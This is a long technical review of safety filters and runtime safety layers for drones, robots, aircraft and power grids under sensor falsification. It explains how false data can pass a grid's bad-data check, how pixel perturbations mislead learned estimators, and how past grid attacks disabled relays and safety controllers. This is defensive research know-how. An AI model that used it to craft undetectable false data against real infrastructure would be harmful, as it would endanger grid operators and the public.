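In a simulated test of the secure filter, a vehicle had to stay within a horizontal band. Two of its five sensors gave false measurements, and any three sensors were normally enough to determine its state. Without the filter, the remote controller received data showing the vehicle on its path while it was actually leaving the band. The filter kept the vehicle inside the band and changed commands only near the edge. The redundancy disappeared in some situations, such as when the vehicle stood still, so the number of sensors alone does not guarantee that the state can be determined.

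### The drone tests

The same approach has worked on a physical drone. *Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) extended it to sensors with a limited amount of noise. Each plausible state then becomes a small region instead of a point, and the filter adds a margin to match. The drone had two copies of each of four measurements, its position and speed in two horizontal directions. The researchers falsified one of the eight and instructed the drone to fly a circuit close to the edge of a square area.

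With an ordinary safety filter, the drone left the square under two of the four kinds of falsification in simulation and three of the four on the real aircraft. Each time, the researchers then switched on the secure filter, and the drone returned to the square and resumed its flight. Under one kind of falsification, it stayed further from one side of the square than necessary.

The hardware test was easier than a real attack in that its second set of measurements was an exact copy of the first. Two independent units would disagree slightly even without an attacker, and the filter would have to allow for this. The researchers leave independent units and physical attacks on the sensors to later work. When no command suited all the plausible states, the software made the drone stop and hover. Hovering is a sensible fallback for a quadrotor inside a fenced area, but a fixed-wing aircraft has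 no equivalent.

The defender also has to choose s carefully, because it counts false sensors, not attackers, and one action may corrupt several sensors at once. Two satellite navigation receivers on the same drone receive the same signals, so a single false broadcast could affect both. A defender who counts them as independent would overstate the protection.

### What the reconstruction costs

The number of sensor groups to check grows quickly. It is 8 with 8 sensors and 1 false, 462 with 11 and 5, and more than 30 million with 30 and 10. The general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with its size. A long search is too slow for a filter that must produce a command twenty times a second.

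*Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of the search by not computing the exact list of plausible states. The method splits the system's motion into separate components and counts how many sensors support each possible value of each component. It drops the values with too little support and adds up the worst remaining value of each component. Some of these worst values could never occur together, so the resulting limit is stricter than necessary, but never too loose.

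The researchers compared the methods on a small unstable system with 11 sensors, 5 of which gave false readings. The unfiltered controller left the safe region, and all the filters kept the system inside it. The faster filter stayed further from the edge and changed the commands more, though they describe the extra cost as comparable. The method assumes a linear system without measurement noise, and at least 9 of the 11 sensors had to be able to register each component of the motion, a level of redundancy few machines have.

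### How much the filter has to find out

A filter does not always need to know the system's whole state. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) studies a mobile phone network in which a learned controller manages the radio equipment and a monitor hands control to a simple fallback when the network approaches an unsafe condition. Many of the measurements come from handsets, which an attacker can buy. The monitor only needs to know which side of the safety boundary the network is on. In the paper's example, the monitor could recover the full state with at most 1 false measurement channel, recognise an outage in a single cell with up to 2, and recognise an overload of the whole network with up to 3.

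Al-Eryani also proves that, if measurements have no noise, a monitor that interrupts the controller only when necessary can guarantee safety against q false channels if and only if the safety-relevant quantity can still be determined after any 2q channels are removed. Without that redundancy, an attacker can make a safe course of events and an unsafe one produce identical measurements, so no detector can tell them apart, however much data or computing power it has.

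The secure safety filter of Tan and colleagues can work with half the redundancy that Al-Eryani's condition requires because the filter may correct a command that was in fact safe, whereas Al-Eryani's condition applies to a monitor that must not interrupt unnecessarily. Al-Eryani reaches a similar answer for systems with less redundancy than the condition requires. The best monitor for these systems considers every state that fits the measurements and intervenes if any of them is too close to the safety boundary. It doesn't miss real danger, but an attacker who can make a safe state look dangerous can force the fallback to take over. A defender with too few sensors therefore has to choose between missing some attacks and letting attackers interrupt the service.

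The calculated number of false channels that a system can tolerate is also sensitive to small errors in the model. When Al-Eryani estimated the model from data, an error of less than one per cent changed the number by a factor of three. A defender who reports such a number should also state how clearly the sensors must distinguish the states for the number to hold.

### Channels the attacker cannot reach

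All these results improve if the defender can be certain of a few measurements. In Al-Eryani's network, trusting three counters inside the base station that handsets could not influence raised the tolerable number of false channels from 2 to 6. Three was the smallest number of trusted counters that could determine the state by themselves, so it no longer mattered how many of the other channels were false. Placing a few protected sensors well may therefore help more than adding many ordinary ones.

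Signing the measurements is not enough to make them trustworthy. Al-Eryani describes a handset that causes a disturbance in the network and then reports it truthfully. Every signature is valid, but the measurements still lead the controller to do what the attacker wants.

Another way to protect the channel is to shorten it by placing the filter on the machine. *A Modular Safety Filter for Safety-Certified Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bajelani, Attar and colleagues, 2024) does this, with the filter reading the machine's sensors over a local connection. The main controller can be elsewhere and communicate over an open network. Anyone who controls that network can falsify what the controller receives and sends, but every command still has to pass the local filter. The safety guarantee holds however large the falsification is, and it requires no attack detector. In a simulation of 20 mobile robots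 moving in formation, the filters kept working during attacks that no detection system on the controller's side could have detected.

This arrangement depends on the attacker being unable to reach the local connection, and Bajelani and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may need changes if the attacker can. A false satellite signal or a loud sound aimed at a motion sensor also defeats the arrangement, because it corrupts the measurement before it enters any cable. Every machine also needs a computer that can search for a safe course of action at each cycle.

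If the defender cannot protect any sensor in advance, the system can try to identify the false ones while it runs. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (Andersson and Dán, 2026) describes a system that infers which sensors are compromised from the alarms of several detectors and a map of which sensors feed which outputs. The system switches off the suspects and continues with the rest. It also chooses some commands to make competing explanations predict different readings, so that they are easier to tell apart. On an inverted pendulum, this did better than methods that discount outliers or fall back on predictions, especially during long attacks. Because its inferences are probabilistic, it lacks the worst-case guarantee of secure reconstruction, and a mistaken inference could remove an uncompromised sensor.

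### Cameras and other learned estimators

The methods so far assume that a sensor is either trustworthy or false. That distinction is less clear for a camera, because a neural network turns the image into a state estimate, and small changes to many pixels can shift that estimate a long way even though the image looks normal. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) assumes that the attacker may know the network completely and alter every pixel, but only by up to a fixed amount. It also assumes a known bound on the estimator's error on unaltered images.

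At each step, the filter considers every original image that could have produced the one it received. Verification software calculates upper and lower limits on the network's output over all these images, without testing them one at a time. Adding the estimator's ordinary error gives a range for each state variable, and the true state must lie within these ranges. The filter then checks whether the requested command would be safe starting from any state in the ranges, even under the worst disturbance. It passes the command if so, and otherwise chooses the one whose worst possible outcome is least bad. In the tank, using such ranges would mean calculating the inflow for the highest level that the readings allow.

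The proof that the true state stays in the safe set needs two conditions. Near the edge of the safe set, a single direction of correction must be safe from every state within the ranges, and the ranges must be small compared with that set. Engineers can check the first condition in advance, but the system has to check the second while it runs, because it depends on the image.

The main test used a simulated aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second, with a camera view of the runway. Under attack, the aircraft left the runway without the filter but stayed on it with the filter. So did 100,000 simulated trajectories that started from other states consistent with the same images. For a few metres, the calculated ranges of possible states extended past the runway's edge, so the filter could not rule out that the aircraft had already left it. The filter commanded the hardest possible right turn,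 which was the correct direction from every state in those ranges. Each step took 0.032 seconds, well within the 0.1 seconds between commands.

A second test estimated position from distances to four landmarks, using a smaller network that needed only 0.0042 seconds per step. Attacks caused larger errors when most of the landmarks stood in a line, because landmarks in a line give little information about movement across it. An ordinary filter did not keep all the simulated courses safe, but GUARDIAN did, and it was more cautious where the estimate was easier to disturb.

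GUARDIAN outperforms a fixed margin mostly because it can vary how cautious it is. The methods were compared on a simple one-dimensional system where measurements were far more vulnerable near one edge than the other. The robust control barrier function of Nanayakkara and colleagues kept the same distance from both edges. A self-adjusting version came closer to the edges but crossed the vulnerable one. The measurement-robust version was more cautious than GUARDIAN, and when the error grew it could no longer find any acceptable command. Rober and colleagues note that none of these rival methods was designed for attacks, and they chose the test themselves, so the results are better evidence of how the methods differ than of which would work best on a real machine.

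The method computes the safe set in advance on a grid of states, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The proof covers only machines that have a single command or that engineers can split into parts with one command each. The runway images had only 8 by 16 pixels, and a larger network takes longer to verify. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker stays within the limit on pixel changes, but nothing in the system enforces that limit. It doesn't cover an attacker who can replace the whole image or put a misleading object in front of the camera.

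## Protecting power grid control from false data

False measurements are a problem on a larger scale in a power grid than in a drone or a taxiing aircraft. The grid's sensors sit in substations that may be hundreds of miles apart, and a control centre acts on their readings but cannot inspect the sensors. The frequency of the alternating current is one of the quantities operators guard most closely.

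### Frequency control and protection relays

The large generators on a grid turn in step, and their speed sets the grid's frequency, which is 50 hertz (cycles per second) in Europe and 60 in North America. The frequency stays constant only while the generators supply as much power as customers use. If demand exceeds supply, the generators give up some of their stored energy and slow down, so the frequency falls, and it rises if supply exceeds demand.

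Grids correct their frequency in stages, and *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters* (Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese, 2026) describes the first two. In primary control, power plants respond to frequency changes within seconds and stop the fall or rise. Secondary control then adjusts their power settings over tens of seconds to minutes to bring the frequency back to normal. Secondary control relies on a control centre that receives measurements and sends commands over a network, with little human involvement. Mohamed and colleagues point out that common energy-sector protocols lack authentication and encryption, so an attacker who gets into the network can change the measurements.

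A protection relay is a local device that measures an electrical quantity and opens a circuit breaker if the quantity passes a set limit. It is a simple runtime safety layer, and its boundary is often public. Mohamed and colleagues take their settings from a published standard, IEEE 1547. With these settings, a relay on a 60-hertz grid disconnects a generator within 160 milliseconds if the frequency rises above 61.8 hertz or falls below about 56.5 hertz (1.03 and 0.942 times the normal value). Another relay disconnects the generator if the frequency changes too fast.

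Disconnection protects the generator from damage, but it also takes power away from a grid that may already be short of it. The frequency then falls further, and relays at other generators may disconnect them too. The initial speed of the fall depends on the grid's inertia:

M · (rate of change of frequency) = supply − demand

Supply and demand are fractions of the grid's capacity, frequency is a fraction of its normal value, and M, in seconds, reflects the energy stored in the spinning machines. If a 60-hertz grid loses a tenth of its supply, its frequency starts to fall at 0.6 hertz per second when M is 10 seconds, and at 3 hertz per second when M is 2 seconds. The faster rate is the limit that Mohamed and colleagues set for the rate-of-change relay. In a small grid with little inertia, one unnecessary disconnection can therefore set off others.

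Relays sometimes trip on false readings even without an attacker. In August 2016, a wildfire in southern California caused faults on transmission lines, and nearly 1,200 megawatts of solar generation stopped, although the faults had not cut off any solar plants. *1200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption*, a report by NERC, the body that oversees grid reliability in North America, attributes the loss to inverters, the devices that turn the output of solar panels into alternating current. Some disconnected based on near-instantaneous frequency measurements, which faults can distort. The main cause, according to National Law Review's *NERC Issues Recommendations on Inverter-related Solar Outages*, was a false reading below 57 hertz. The manufacturers recommended adding a time delay so that a momentary false reading would no longer disconnect a plant.

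Poorly chosen limits can also do harm when the readings are correct. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, lists generator disconnections among the many interacting causes of the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. Power Magazine reports that some plants had set their overvoltage relays below the required limits and so disconnected too early. The rules also left little room for error, because they allowed the 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts for short periods but required some generators to stay connected only up to that voltage. A grid operator therefore can't make the system safer simply by making every relay more sensitive.

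An attacker can cause an unnecessary disconnection even if every relay works correctly. False data leads the controllers to push the real frequency past a limit, and the relay then disconnects a generator that was in no danger before the attack.

### What the bad-data check misses

Control centres have long compared meter readings with each other to find faulty meters. Suppose the meter on the line into a substation reads 50 megawatts, and the meters on its two outgoing lines read 30 and 25. If the substation uses no power itself, at least one reading must be wrong. State estimation applies the same reasoning to the whole grid by finding the voltages that best fit all the readings. The bad-data check then squares the gap between each reading and the value calculated from those voltages, adds up the squares, giving more weight to more accurate meters, and raises an alarm if the total exceeds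 a threshold.

This check tests whether the readings agree with one another and with the model of the grid, but not whether they are true. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) showed that an attacker who knows how the grid is connected, and can alter the right meters, can make false readings that pass the check. The control centre then accepts a wrong picture of the grid without an alarm. The paper demonstrated this in simulations on standard test grids with between 9 and 300 buses, the points where lines, generators and loads connect. The largest grid had 1,122 meters, and in most cases altering 10 of them was enough to put a chosen error into one estimated quantity.

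The longer journal version, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), qualifies this result. The layout of a grid changes often with maintenance and breakdowns, and normally only the power company's control centre has the current version. Many meters are in substations with physical protection. Control room staff usually take part in decisions, and experienced operators might notice that something is wrong. The study also used a simplified linear model, which is less accurate for large grids. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, weaken this last reservation by finding the same limit in the full nonlinear model, even when the attacker lacks detailed knowledge of the grid. They conclude that operators need defences beyond consistency checks, which are still the main method in practice.

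### Protected sensors and independent measurements

The usual remedy is to protect some meters from tampering. If the protected meters alone are enough to determine the grid's state, any false state will conflict with at least one of their readings, and the bad-data check will work again. The trusted counters in Al-Eryani's mobile network rely on the same principle, but a grid needs many more protected readings. In the simplified model, a grid with 300 buses has 299 unknown voltage angles, so the operator would have to protect at least 299 meters to rule out every false state. On the largest grid that Liu and colleagues tested, that would be more than a quarter of the meters.

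Phasor measurement units reduce this number. Each unit measures the voltage angle at its own bus directly, using an accurate clock usually set by satellite. If it also measures the currents on the connecting lines, the control centre can calculate the angles at neighbouring buses. Liu and colleagues describe earlier work that used these units to provide a second source for readings that had none, so that the bad-data check could find errors in them. However, that work was about faulty meters, and an attacker might be able to falsify phasor readings too, because they also travel over a network.

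Research on both remedies continued in 2026. *Joint Sensor Deployment and Physics-Informed Graph Transformer for Smart Grid Attack Detection* (March 2026) treats sensor placement and attack detection as one problem. *Attention-Enhanced Graph Filtering for False Data Injection Attack Detection and Localization* (2026) represents the grid as a network of connected buses and aims to locate false data that the ordinary check would miss. An operator would still have to test such a detector against an adaptive attacker.

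Two other remedies have more limited use. Secure state reconstruction would have to search far too many groups of sensors on a grid with a thousand meters. Moving target defence changes some of the grid's settings so that the attacker's knowledge of its layout goes out of date.

Many sites lack much simpler protections. CERT Polska, the Polish incident response team that investigated the December 2025 attacks, found that some controllers at the wind and solar farms could verify the digital signature on new firmware, the software built into a device. None of these controllers had the feature switched on, according to the team's *Energy Sector Incident Report*.

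### A barrier at the generator

Mohamed and colleagues accept that false data may reach the control centre without raising an alarm, and try to prevent the damage at the generator. Their safety filter runs in the generator's local controller, much as Bajelani and colleagues placed theirs on each robot. It checks each command that sets the generator's output against the barrier condition, and changes the command only as much as needed to keep the frequency and its rate of change within the relay limits. It can do this without detecting the attack or predicting what the correct command would have been.

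The filter measures the frequency and its rate of change at the generator. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a system's state from noisy measurements, supplies the quantities the sensors do not measure, such as the turbine's mechanical power.

The filter has to look ahead because a command takes time to change the frequency. The command moves the governor, which regulates the turbine, then the turbine changes the mechanical power, and then the generator speeds up or slows down. A correction made when the frequency reached the limit would come too late. The filter therefore uses a model of the generator to predict the frequency and its rate of change 250 milliseconds ahead and applies the barrier condition to the predicted values.

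Mohamed and colleagues express the limits per unit, as fractions of the normal frequency. The frequency must stay within 0.03 per unit of normal, or 1.8 hertz on a 60-hertz grid, and its rate of change must stay within 0.05 per unit per second, or 3 hertz per second. The 0.03 limit comes from the overfrequency relay. The underfrequency relay would allow a fall of 0.058, but the filter uses 0.03 in both directions, which leaves extra margin on the low side. Anyone building the filter should use these limits rather than the barrier functions as printed, which compare a squared deviation with an unsquared limit and, taken literally, would allow the frequency to deviate by about 0.17 per unit.

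The setting α has the same role as in the tank but a different scale. The filter uses a logarithmic barrier, which grows without limit as the predicted frequency approaches the edge of the safe set. The condition limits the barrier's rate of increase to α divided by the barrier's current value, so the closer the system is to the edge, the more slowly it may approach.

The researchers tested the filter in a detailed simulation of a rural distribution system in Ontario. The system ran as a microgrid, a small grid that can operate while disconnected from the main one. They chose a microgrid because its low inertia makes it more vulnerable. The filter protected the microgrid's 2.5 MVA generator, which can supply at most about 2.5 megawatts.

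In the first test, a falsified command made the frequency change fast enough to trip the rate-of-change relay. The filter kept the rate within its limit with α at both 3 and 20, with a larger margin at 3. In the second test, a different false command would have tripped the overfrequency relay, but the filter, with α at 1, kept the frequency below the limit. The filter did not intervene during a weaker attack that would not have tripped a relay. This is correct behavior, but it means the data can be false even when the filter does not intervene.

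A filter that interfered with ordinary recovery could cause the harm it is meant to prevent, so Mohamed and colleagues also simulated two disturbances without an attacker. After a sudden large increase in load, the existing controls restored the frequency and the filter changed nothing. After a short circuit across all three phases of a line, the line's own relay isolated the fault and the frequency settled again without interference from the filter. They explain that protective relays act within milliseconds, before the filter can react, and that the existing controls were already moving the frequency back towards normal.

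These results are encouraging but narrow, because the study covers only one generator, one grid, one general shape of false signal and two ordinary disturbances. It doesn't show how often the filter would intervene unnecessarily over a year of operation. The filter is also limited to changing the generator's own command, so if a large load disconnects at the same moment, the frequency may cross the limit whatever the filter does. This is a reason to prefer a lower α, which gives a larger margin.

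Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the filter should also raise an alarm each time it changes a command. Operators could then check the network for intruders, isolate the affected channels, and study the recorded commands afterwards. However, a false alarm would make staff search for an attacker unnecessarily.

### How far to trust a local measurement

The protection depends on the researchers' assumption that attackers would find it "highly infeasible" to compromise the local measurements. If the local frequency reading is false, the filter fails as any filter does when its state estimate is false. The filter also cannot help when a relay receives a false reading, because the relay will disconnect the generator whatever the command is.

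The assumption is reasonable for a sensor wired directly to a controller that has no remote connection, because an intruder in the control centre's network cannot reach the sensor and would usually need physical access to falsify its readings. The assumption is much weaker for an unstaffed site that engineers manage over the internet. At the Polish wind and solar farms, the attackers entered through the remote-access devices, then reached the controllers and, in two cases, the protection relays. CERT Polska does not report that they falsified any measurements, but they were well inside the area that Mohamed and colleagues treat as safe. An attacker with that much access might also be able to switch the filter off.

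Local measurements can also be wrong by accident, as they were at the Californian solar plants. The frequency's rate of change is especially hard to measure because calculating it from successive readings amplifies noise. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) raises this problem for inverters and recommends designing the frequency measurement, the rate-of-change calculation and the safety filter together. The paper describes safety filters for frequency control as a potential research direction, and suggests the same for a filter that would check the control centre's own commands to prevent them from overloading a transmission line.

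Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese designed a filter for each inverter that uses only local estimates of frequency and its rate of change, with no communication between sites. An ideal filter would need information from the whole grid, so they calculated a bound on how far the grid's behaviour under the local filters could drift from the ideal. The bound grows with the measurement error, so an engineer can use it to estimate how far a given error could push the frequency past its limit. The study did not include an attacker.

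They tested the filters in simulation on a standard grid with 39 buses. The filters had to keep the frequency within 0.07 hertz of normal, a far tighter band than the relay limits. After a sudden load increase totaling 525 megawatts, several frequencies fell below the band without the filters but stayed inside it with them. When the researchers limited the power that the inverters could supply, two inverters reached their maximum and the frequency at one of them fell below the band. The filters prevented all violations when their response time was below about 0.012 seconds, but violations grew with longer delays. A local filter therefore needs spare power and a fast response as well as a true measurement.

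### A shield for learned controllers

Other researchers want learned controllers to manage the flow of power through the grid, where the danger is an overloaded line. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) adds a runtime safety layer, or shield, to such a controller. The controller, trained by trial and error in a simulator, proposes an action such as disconnecting a line. The shield then simulates the grid one step ahead. If the load on any line would exceed 98% of its capacity, the shield blocks the action and does nothing instead.

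The hardest test removed a transmission line from a small simulated grid. The results are averages over 20 runs of at most 200 steps each. The hierarchical controller in the last row chooses from a short list of simple actions.

| Controller | Steps survived | Highest line load, as a share of capacity | Actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, without a shield | 50.35 | 121% | 0 |
| Ordinary, with the shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
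| Hierarchical, with the shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield roughly tripled the survival time of the ordinary controller, but lines still became overloaded, with an average peak of 114%. This result contradicts Malik's claim that the shield enforces safety whatever the controller does. Blocking a bad action isn't enough if, after the outage, doing nothing also overloads a line. The hierarchical controller did much better and the shield hardly ever intervened, so most of the improvement in the last row probably comes from the controller.

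Malik then moved the controllers to a 118-bus grid without retraining them. All the versions survived the full 200 steps, including the ordinary controller with no shield. That controller's highest line load was 88%, compared with 87% for the hierarchical controller with the shield. The test shows that combining hierarchical control with a shield can work on a larger grid, but it doesn't show that this grid needed a shield.

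Malik tested the shield against mistakes by the controller, not against an attacker or false measurements. The shield was given the complete, true state of the simulated grid and made its predictions with the simulator's own model. In a real control centre, it would have to use the state estimate, which false data can corrupt without triggering the bad-data check.

### What attackers have done so far

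The attackers in the best-known public incidents used more direct methods. In December 2015, intruders at three Ukrainian power companies took over the operators' control systems and opened circuit breakers remotely, so they did not need to deceive a controller with false data. LMU's *OT Security Notes* (2026) reports that 225,000 customers lost power for one to six hours.

A year later, malicious software caused a brief blackout at a transmission substation in Kyiv. According to Virus Bulletin's *Anatomy of an attack* (2019), this was the first time that software had disrupted a grid semi-autonomously. Dragos, an industrial security company, found that the attackers had also tried to disable protective relays, probably to physically damage equipment. The attempt failed. The relays are a runtime safety layer, and the attackers tried to stop them from working rather than find commands they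 would accept.

The Triton attack of 2017 went further. It targeted a petrochemical plant in the Middle East, where separate safety controllers shut the process down in an emergency. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes how the attackers moved through the plant's networks to these controllers and installed software that gave them remote control. Bugs in that software caused an anomaly that several controllers detected, and the plant automatically went into a safe state. The shutdown led investigators to the intrusion. With full control of the safety system, the attackers could have prevented an emergency shutdown, so the system's exact limits would hardly have mattered.

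The attacks in Poland on 29 December 2025 hit at least 30 wind and solar farms. The sites lost contact with the grid operators but kept generating electricity, and CERT Polska concluded that losing all of them would not have destabilised the national grid. The relays that the attackers disabled still had a standard account with its default password, though the manufacturer's recommended set-up would have closed that account automatically. On the same day, security software blocked an attempt to destroy data at a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers.

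A second heating plant, which serves about 50,000 people, fared worse. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the intrusion from a wind farm through a private mobile network that the grid operator used to communicate with its sites. A misconfiguration allowed any device on that network to contact any other. The attackers stopped several industrial controllers, shutting down a steam turbine and the water treatment system. Staff restored the controllers from backups, and customers did not lose heat or electricity.

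In these attacks, the attackers disabled safety equipment, took control of it or gave harmful commands directly. None is known to have exploited a filter's boundary, either by using false measurements to steer a system past it or by finding harmful commands that the filter would accept. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence about how dangerous such an attack would be, because frequency filters like those Mohamed and colleagues propose were still a research subject in 2026 and attackers have had few chances to encounter one.

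The incidents make secure access the first priority for grid operators today. The FBI recommends keeping safety systems on isolated networks, sending their data out only through one-way gateways, and alerting operators whenever someone puts a safety controller into programming mode. CERT Polska advises companies to treat a private mobile network as no more trustworthy than the internet, to stop devices on it from contacting one another, and to change default passwords. A barrier at the generator adds protection against false commands from outside only if the attacker cannot log in to the device that runs the barrier.

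Investigators may also fail to recognise an attack that uses false data. Staff at the second Polish heating plant, where maintenance was under way, first blamed the shutdown on a contractor's mistake. CERT Polska suspected an attack only because it knew of the other attacks that day. The attackers had wrecked the device they came in through, and the staff had reset the controllers, which erased their logs.

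## Checking that a safe action exists near the boundary

A safety filter can fail even when every measurement is accurate, because the machine may have no safe command left near the boundary. The tank's filter can always close the valve, but a vehicle cannot stop instantly, so its filter has to act while there is still room to stop.

### A car with weak brakes

Suppose a car is travelling at speed v towards a stationary obstacle at distance d, and its brakes can slow it by at most 4 m/s². Its shortest stopping distance is v²/(2 · 4), or v²/8, which is 12.5 metres at 10 m/s, 50 metres at 20 m/s and 112.5 metres at 30 m/s.

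The designer adopts the familiar rule of staying two seconds away, so h = d − 2v. If the car brakes at rate b, the barrier condition becomes

b ≥ (v − α · (d − 2v)) / 2

This formula does not include the braking limit of 4. The table shows what happens if the driver holds a steady speed until the filter intervenes, and the filter brakes at the limit whenever the formula requires more. The fifth column gives the hardest braking the formula would require if the brakes had no limit.

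| Speed | α | Stopping distance | Filter starts braking at | Hardest braking required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 2 | 12.5 m | 25 m | 3.2 m/s² | No collision |
| 20 m/s | 2 | 50 m | 50 m | 6.3 m/s² | Collision at 4.4 m/s |
| 20 m/s | 0.5 | 50 m | 80 m | 3.7 m/s² | No collision |
| 30 m/s | 0.5 | 112.5 m | 120 m | 5.5 m/s² | Collision at 4.5 m/s |

In the second row, the filter does nothing until the car is 50 metres away, the last point at which full braking would stop it in time. The filter then brakes gently at first, as the formula prescribes, and reaches full braking about 0.3 seconds later. By then the car needs 47 metres to stop and has only 44.

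Lowering α to 0.5 prevents the collision at 20 m/s but not at 30 m/s, so a setting that works for one task can be wrong for another. At 20 m/s, the lower setting also makes the filter brake 30 metres earlier than necessary. *Prediction-Based Control Barrier Functions for Input-Constrained Safety Critical Systems* (2024) also describes the problem of a barrier condition taking effect too close to the boundary.

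The mistake is to assume that every state that obeys the two-second rule is in the safe set. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 40 metres from an obstacle, obeys the rule but can no longer stop in time. Such states are more likely when the car has to satisfy several constraints at once. For example, a car with an obstacle ahead and a truck close behind may be able to satisfy either distance limit but not both.

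### Ordinary requests to humanoid robots

Humanoid robots are especially prone to this failure because they have to keep many body parts away from obstacles at once. In *Not an Accident*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied seven filter algorithms for such robots. Each has a setting for how fast the robot must move back towards safety, which they call the escape rate. If the rate is too low, a fast-moving arm can hit an obstacle before the filter turns it around. If the rate is too high, the joints cannot achieve it, so no available command satisfies the filter's condition.

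In one simulated case, raising the escape rate prevented the collision, but raising it further brought the collision back. The part of the arm nearest the obstacle kept changing, for example from wrist to elbow, and the motors could not move every part away equally fast. Four of the seven algorithms can relax their constraints when no command satisfies them all, so the filter always has a command to send, but that command may be unsafe.

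The robots in the study could complete either their original task or a second, ordinary task. But doing the second task first left the robot in a state from which the original task ended in a collision or a standstill. Bao and colleagues found such cases for all seven algorithms in simulation. They then reproduced one case for each algorithm on a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, and saw the same kind of failure every time. The physical tests used only the robot's upper body and one fixed obstacle.

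The study shows that such failures are possible, but not how common they are. The researchers chose both the obstacle's position and the tasks in the simulations that established the weakness, and they say they cannot estimate the risk for an arbitrary room and task. The filters were also still in industry trials and were not part of humanoids' default configurations.

The assumed attacker has no special access to the robot but knows the filter, its settings, the layout of the room and the robot's next task. An attacker could plausibly learn about the filter by buying the same model and examining it. Predicting the exact task and the position of every obstacle would be harder in a busy hospital. Bao and colleagues left out errors in the robot's perception, which could disrupt the attack.

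The attack also depends on users being able to insert a task before one the robot has already scheduled. Bao and colleagues assume they can and do not test how a user would get a request inserted. The assumption is reasonable for a delivery robot that saves time by serving nearby requests first, but the operator controls the scheduling software and can restrict insertion. The operator would have reason to check task sequences even without an attacker, because two honest users could produce the same sequence by accident.

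A filter can work one step at a time if its function h already accounts for what the machine can do. Bao and colleagues criticize filters that compute a command for the current step without checking whether a safe command will exist later. They go too far in concluding that an adversary can always steer such a filter into failure unless the filter predicts the future or lets the robot temporarily reverse its task.

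### Building the machine's limits into the boundary

For the car, the designer can replace the two-second rule with h = d − v²/8, the distance left after a full stop. The barrier condition then becomes

b ≥ 4 − 4 · α · h / v

As long as h is not negative, this never requires braking harder than 4 m/s². With α at 2 and a speed of 20 m/s, the filter starts braking at 60 metres, only 10 metres earlier than the filter that failed, and the car stops in time. But the guarantee holds only if the car can actually brake at 4 m/s². On a wet road that halves the braking, the stopping distance is 100 metres, so the filter again starts too late.

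Most machines have no such simple formula. In *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions*, Agrawal and Panagou (2021) start with the states the designer's rule allows and repeatedly remove some until every remaining state has an available command that satisfies the barrier condition. They simulated a car required to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind another, with braking limited to 0.25 g. An ordinary filter started braking after 5.0 seconds, reached the braking limit at 5.9 seconds and broke the gap rule. The new filter started braking at 2.9 seconds and kept the required gap.

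This method permits a smaller set of states, which may exclude some that are safe. The designer also has to choose several functions, which Agrawal and Panagou did arbitrarily in this example, and then verify the result. They verify it by searching numerically for the worst state, which such a search can miss. For linear systems, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) derives explicit conditions that can certify a whole region under some kinds of command limit.

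### Keeping a manoeuvre in reserve

Another way to ensure that a safe command exists is to choose a backup manoeuvre in advance. With a backup barrier function, the filter simulates the manoeuvre from the current state, and h is the smallest margin along the way. The manoeuvre must end in a state where the machine can safely remain, such as a standstill for a car. The filter then limits commands so that the manoeuvre stays available.

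A poor backup manoeuvre makes the filter more restrictive. If the car's backup braked at only 2 m/s², the filter would have to allow 100 metres to stop from 20 m/s, even though the car can stop in 50. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) makes the general point that the set of recoverable states depends on the chosen backup.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a backup filter on a modified F-16, with a level 180-degree turn as the backup. The filter mixes the pilot's command with the backup command and gives the backup more weight as the margin shrinks:

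command = (1 − λ) · pilot's command + λ · backup command

Here λ is close to 0 far from the edge and equals 1 at the edge. In one test, the pilot tried to fly through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then a floor of 18,700 feet, and the filter kept the aircraft between them.

The researchers count all 14 test points as successes. In a separate test of g-force limits, however, the measured force briefly exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g because the aircraft responds slightly late to commands. A designer should therefore leave a margin for such delays. A pilot who deliberately pushes against the limits is a good stand-in for an attacker who can give any command but cannot falsify measurements, although a few flights cannot cover every sequence of commands.

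Predictive filters also use a backup, but they check a plan that follows the main controller for a while and then switches to the backup. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018), an early example, requires each plan to end in a set of states that the machine can stay within. Once the filter has one such plan, it has one at the next step, because it can continue the old plan.

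These methods can intervene needlessly because whether they override the main controller depends on whether the backup would work. Kim and colleagues simulated a robot in a narrow hallway with a side pocket for refuge, where a fast obstacle repeatedly swept the hallway's full width. They compared a backup barrier function with two predictive filters, model predictive shielding and gatekeeper. Model predictive shielding always tests a switch to the backup after a single control interval, while gatekeeper looks for the latest time at which the switch would still be safe.

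The backup barrier function left the main controller's command unchanged 28.8% of the time, and shielding did so 55.3% of the time. Under both, the robot kept retreating to the pocket and never reached its goal. Gatekeeper left the command unchanged 87.5% of the time, and the robot got through. Testing the switching times in parallel instead of one after another cut the time per decision from about 11 milliseconds to 1.3. Gatekeeper still needs a good backup, an accurate model and a long enough planning horizon.

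### Searching for a safe plan by sampling

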